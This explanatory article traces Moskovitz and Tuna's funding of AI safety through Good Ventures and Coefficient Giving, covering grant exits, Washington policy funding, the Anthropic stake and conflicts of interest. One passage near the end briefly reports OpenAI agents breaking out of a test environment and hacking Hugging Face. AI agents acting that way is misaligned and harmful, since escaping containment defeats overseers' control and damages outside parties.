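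Moskovitz said he had first tried to exclude only the individual grants he would come to regret. But he could not identify them in advance, and he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement to do it for him, so he cut whole categories. In 2014 Tuna had been approving research she had helped to do. Ten years later a large professional staff did the research, but the donors still answered in public for grants they had not studied. Vetoing broad areas was about the only way they could still control the funding without it taking up all their time.

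Moskovitz's most insistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Habryka argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted a community and certain lines of thought while claiming only to trim its priorities. Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to it. He thought the cuts would teach people to avoid unpopular conclusions in a field where nobody yet knows which conclusions are right. He added that the willingness to take up strange questions had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn, in the first place. Moskovitz found that hard to believe and suspected that a different movement might have built a much larger coalition of donors.

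Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from working on new funding programmes, including one called Lightspeed Grants. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy had any reason to pay for these, since Tallinn was already backing them. Habryka answered that he had wanted money to run Lightspeed, not money to give away, and that its purpose was to bring in donors besides Tallinn. Moskovitz largely accepted the complaint. He wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and he took much of the responsibility for the time lost.

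Nearly a year later Habryka repeated his case on a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said the change came between mid-2023 and early 2024, when in his view Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest. Habryka is not a neutral witness, because he had lost funding and he believes that Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole harm the world.

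The withdrawals are documented, but the motive is partly a guess. Moskovitz once agreed that weird projects harmed the couple as well as effective altruism's reputation, and later complained that readers had reduced everything he wrote to public relations. The simplest reading is that reputation was one of several reasons, and that he minded the association itself at least as much as what people would say about it. The motive made little difference to the grantees. Moskovitz wrote that his apparent power came from the absence of other funders, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. He was right about the cause, but his leaving the board would not have given grantees another funder to apply to.

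Good Ventures later reconsidered some of these exits. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

### Money in Washington

Moskovitz's critics on the forum thought he was too careful about what he funded, while critics in Washington thought his money had too much influence. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as a licence requirement for the most advanced models, would protect leading companies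 with ties to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so the funding was public, and outside groups such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. The OpenAI board seat and Karnofsky's marriage were real ties to AI companies, but they don't establish that anyone placed fellows to help those companies. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would want expert staff in Congress whether or not they knew anyone at OpenAI. The stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on motive, is that when one donor pays for many of the specialists on a subject, lawmakers may mistake their agreement for independent opinion.

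Partisanship made the effects of this dependence worse. Moskovitz is a major donor to Democrats, and he told the forum in 2024 that he was anxious about "potential retribution" for the couple's national political work. Conservative think tanks had reason to be wary of his money, and for a time Good Ventures did not offer them any. That left AI safety with fewer Republican allies just as Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025. By 2026 the Trump administration was openly attacking effective altruism.

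### The call for more funders

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025 under its old name, Open Philanthropy, argued that the field needed other donors. A policy group's donors affect how people receive its advice, so a right-of-centre group does better with right-of-centre donors and a European group with European donors. Many of the strongest grantees also wanted Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budgets, so the couple could not give them more unless other donors did too. For these grantees, each extra dollar from another donor could allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more.

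Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the same article that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It gave the example of technical safety research, which had become more worthwhile as AI systems improved. Open Philanthropy had been slow to act on this and was still catching up, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller, independent fund, had been supporting some of that research.

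Open Philanthropy also wrote in the article that it believed it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was seeking donors, so the figure deserves some caution, but publishing it was awkward because it implied that some of the best opportunities lay outside what its main funder would support.

It also compared the field with climate change, which attracted $9 billion to $15 billion of philanthropy in 2023, about 20 times as much as AI safety and security did in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, several times what McAleese's main funds spent in 2023. One year's growth is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two counts probably include different things, so the 60% figure can't simply be applied to the larger total. By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was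 advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant sums to AI safety, and was looking for others who could give at least $250,000 a year.

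## Anthropic shares, new donors and faster spending, 2025 and 2026

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. A coefficient is a number that multiplies another quantity. In a video about the couple, Forbes explained that "co" also stands for working with many donors, and "efficient" for getting the most good out of each dollar.

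In 2025, Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into funds that other donors could join. Donors who preferred to choose individual grants could ask for a list of them. It had already tested the pooled model on lead poisoning, for which twelve partners put up more than $125 million.

Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% up on the year before. Over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so the couple still supplied about 80% of the total, and probably a larger share of the AI safety funding. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), outside donors had given more than $300 million on the organisation's advice over two years, mostly for global health.

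### Bigger grants, faster decisions

Grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger said this was because AI models had become good enough for useful safety experiments, so the field was now short of money and people more than ideas. He admitted that he had once doubted the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress better than he had. In March 2026 he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time setting up new organisations that would need large sums only later.

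Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, uses a broader category that adds security and the training of new researchers to technical work. The organisation committed $168 million to this category in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

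Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution aims to make alignment more rigorous, partly by having AI systems do some of the theoretical work. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* breaks the sum into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring progress and computing needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days. In 2016, by contrast, a programme officer spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda before a grant of $500,000.

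A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. This will presumably let more bad grants through, which is worth accepting if transformative AI is a few years away but harder to justify otherwise. Coefficient is unsure of the timing but thinks most of the work would be worth doing either way.

In September Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, each working on a problem that nobody has yet taken responsibility for. Coefficient thinks many of the best candidates work at the leading AI companies.

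By then staff time limited the grants more than money did. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled, and named five established groups that could each use another $10 million immediately. Muehlhauser replied that a good group might still be short of money because it was waiting in Coefficient's queue, because additional funding for it fell below Coefficient's bar, or because it was looking for other donors, whose money was scarcer than Coefficient's. Coefficient cannot fill that last gap by hiring more people.

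### The couple's share of the field

The table gives rough totals for AI safety, drawn from public grant lists and the funders' own plans.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
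| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would make its share 70% instead of 72%. Some money appears twice because a few of the smaller funders receive grants from larger ones. If all $50 million in the smaller funders' 2026 row were double-counted, removing it would raise Coefficient's share only to 58%.

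The expected drop to 56% is less certain because it depends on other funders' forecasts. The Longview figure is double what that donor adviser moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, counts biosecurity and cybersecurity as part of its AI work. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%. So the couple's money probably makes up between half and two thirds of the total, much as it did in 2023, although the total has grown many times over.

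In 2026, Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders, two years after he and Moskovitz argued over the withdrawals. Moskovitz is providing part of its initial funding.

The $1 billion for AI from Coefficient seems plausible, because the $2 billion total for all causes in 2026 given in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) is probably too low. Half of that total was due to go to GiveWell's recommendations, so spending $1 billion on AI would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals. But Berger says in the same interview, from late August, that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, when it directed over $1 billion. Muehlhauser had also expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone.

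The amount that reaches researchers in 2026 will be well under $1 billion, because some commitments cover several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, to spend over two years, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

### Malaria and the hurry to spend

By November 2025 the couple had given more than $580 million to AI safety, about a seventh of their total giving. AI's share will be much larger in 2026, but probably still under half, because their spending on global health has also grown. GiveWell had expected Coefficient's support to end after 2025. Instead, Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July raised this to $1 billion. On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria, which killed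 an estimated 610,000 people in 2024 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The commitments for 2026 to 2028 come to $4.5 billion. If funding for AI safety stayed at its 2026 level, it would total about $3 billion over the same three years.

Reid, who leads Coefficient's global health work, says the increase comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who have long wanted to spend faster. He gives two reasons for agreeing with them. First, Coefficient expects much more money for global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and from others. The cheapest ways to save lives will then be easy to fund, so a dollar does more good now. Second, charities need time to hire and to enter new regions before they can use very large sums. In the first 11 months of 2026, Coefficient funded 30 grants for GiveWell, worth $373.4 million of the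 promised $1 billion, which suggests that finding places for the money takes time too.

The couple can afford this pace, but not forever. In November 2025 Forbes estimated Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already set aside for charity. If they spent $2 billion a year from the combined $21 billion and their investments returned 5% after inflation, the money would run out in about 15 years, when Moskovitz would be in his late fifties. The couple said publicly in 2013 that they hoped to have little left when they died. This is close to the first spending rate that could achieve that, provided their fortune stops growing so fast.

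### The Anthropic stake

Some of that growth has come from AI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, the company's first year. He also served as a non-voting observer at its board meetings. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

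Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025. Three months later investors valued all of Anthropic at $380 billion, and on 19 November 2026 it listed on the stock market at $1.5 trillion. If Forbes assumed a valuation of about $380 billion, the shares would have been worth roughly $2 billion at the listing price. A lower assumed valuation would make that figure higher, while any new shares Anthropic issued in between would reduce it. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length a New York Times article that puts the stake at "billions of dollars". The couple's spokesman would not tell the newspaper which nonprofit holds the shares, and no known tax filing names it or gives the shares' value.

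Moskovitz did not celebrate the listing, and told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He thinks AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other leading company should slow down. The couple had also supported OpenAI with the 2017 grant, and Moskovitz later fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial.

### The next donors

The couple's stake is small beside what Anthropic's founders have promised. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values these at $112 billion at the listing price, more than five times the $21 billion Forbes counted for Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. Employees may also give large sums, but many cannot sell or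 donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation's plans are further along. It is a single institution with a budget and announced priorities, and it plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, with perhaps a quarter going to its AI programme. The Anthropic money belongs to many individuals who have yet to decide what to do with it, and Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much of it would come through Coefficient.

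In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, they would give $37 billion, several times what the Gates Foundation spends, and about $11 billion of that would come from Anthropic's founders. If the founders sent a tenth of their share to AI safety, they would match what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026, and Moskovitz and Tuna would no longer be its dominant funders.

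They may give much less. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, as saying that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects the founders to follow through eventually. The value of the pledges also depends on the share price. In March, Transformer put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, about a third of what they were worth at the listing. Anthropic was valued at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, but nine days later Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the same pledges would be worth about $75 billion.

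### Paying for the scrutiny of Anthropic

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the next wave of money for such groups will come from shares in the companies they examine, and that if those shares collapse, the budgets for checking AI will shrink just when the companies may be most tempted to cut corners.

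The money could also make those who scrutinise AI companies less willing to criticise them. Transformer describes a prediction on the EA Forum that donors from the industry will favour charities whose work suits their employers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her organisation money because it serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient turns down many groups for other reasons, and her claim is also somewhat at odds with Moskovitz's own call for Anthropic to slow down.

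Karnofsky's career illustrates the worry. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him, and he went on to lead the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy. The policy recommends that outside bodies review the claims AI companies make about safety, and it bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, and he now helps write the rules under which groups that Open Philanthropy built up might judge the company. This can be a problem even if everyone acts in good faith, because people who share friends, donors and a view of the world can easily overlook the same things.

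Some nonprofits have rules against this. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees when Transformer asked. Transformer has a stake in the question, since Coefficient is its main funder and its publisher takes no donations from staff at the leading AI companies. Rules about individual donors are easier to apply to an employee's cheque than to a grant from a fund that many employees have paid into.

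Berger answers that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Its funding supports this for now, because most of the money still comes from a Facebook fortune. That would change if Anthropic's staff, some of whom Coefficient hopes will donate, became its main donors. Coefficient also has its own AI and biosecurity investments, but Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that equity from them will go to bed nets. A promise like this weakens an organisation's incentive to protect an investment, because it can't spend the gain on its own plans.

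Moskovitz and Tuna only partly removed their conflict of interest by transferring their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. They no longer profit personally when the share price rises, but the nonprofit then has more to give away. Outsiders don't know which nonprofit holds the shares, so they can't tell whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic, or who decides when it sells.

How much damage a crash would do is also uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One relayed a guess of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety is less useful if AI has stalled. This is only partly convincing, since competition or a government decision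 can lower share prices while the technology keeps improving, and the work would then be as urgent as before.

The couple could probably maintain their budget if only Anthropic's value fell, since a $2 billion stake would be about a tenth of the $21 billion that Forbes counted. But Chen suspects that Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI in other ways. In a milder case in 2022, a fall in Meta's shares helped lead Open Philanthropy to pause most new grants for AI safety. If a group relied on Coefficient and Anthropic's employees, both could have less to give at the same time.
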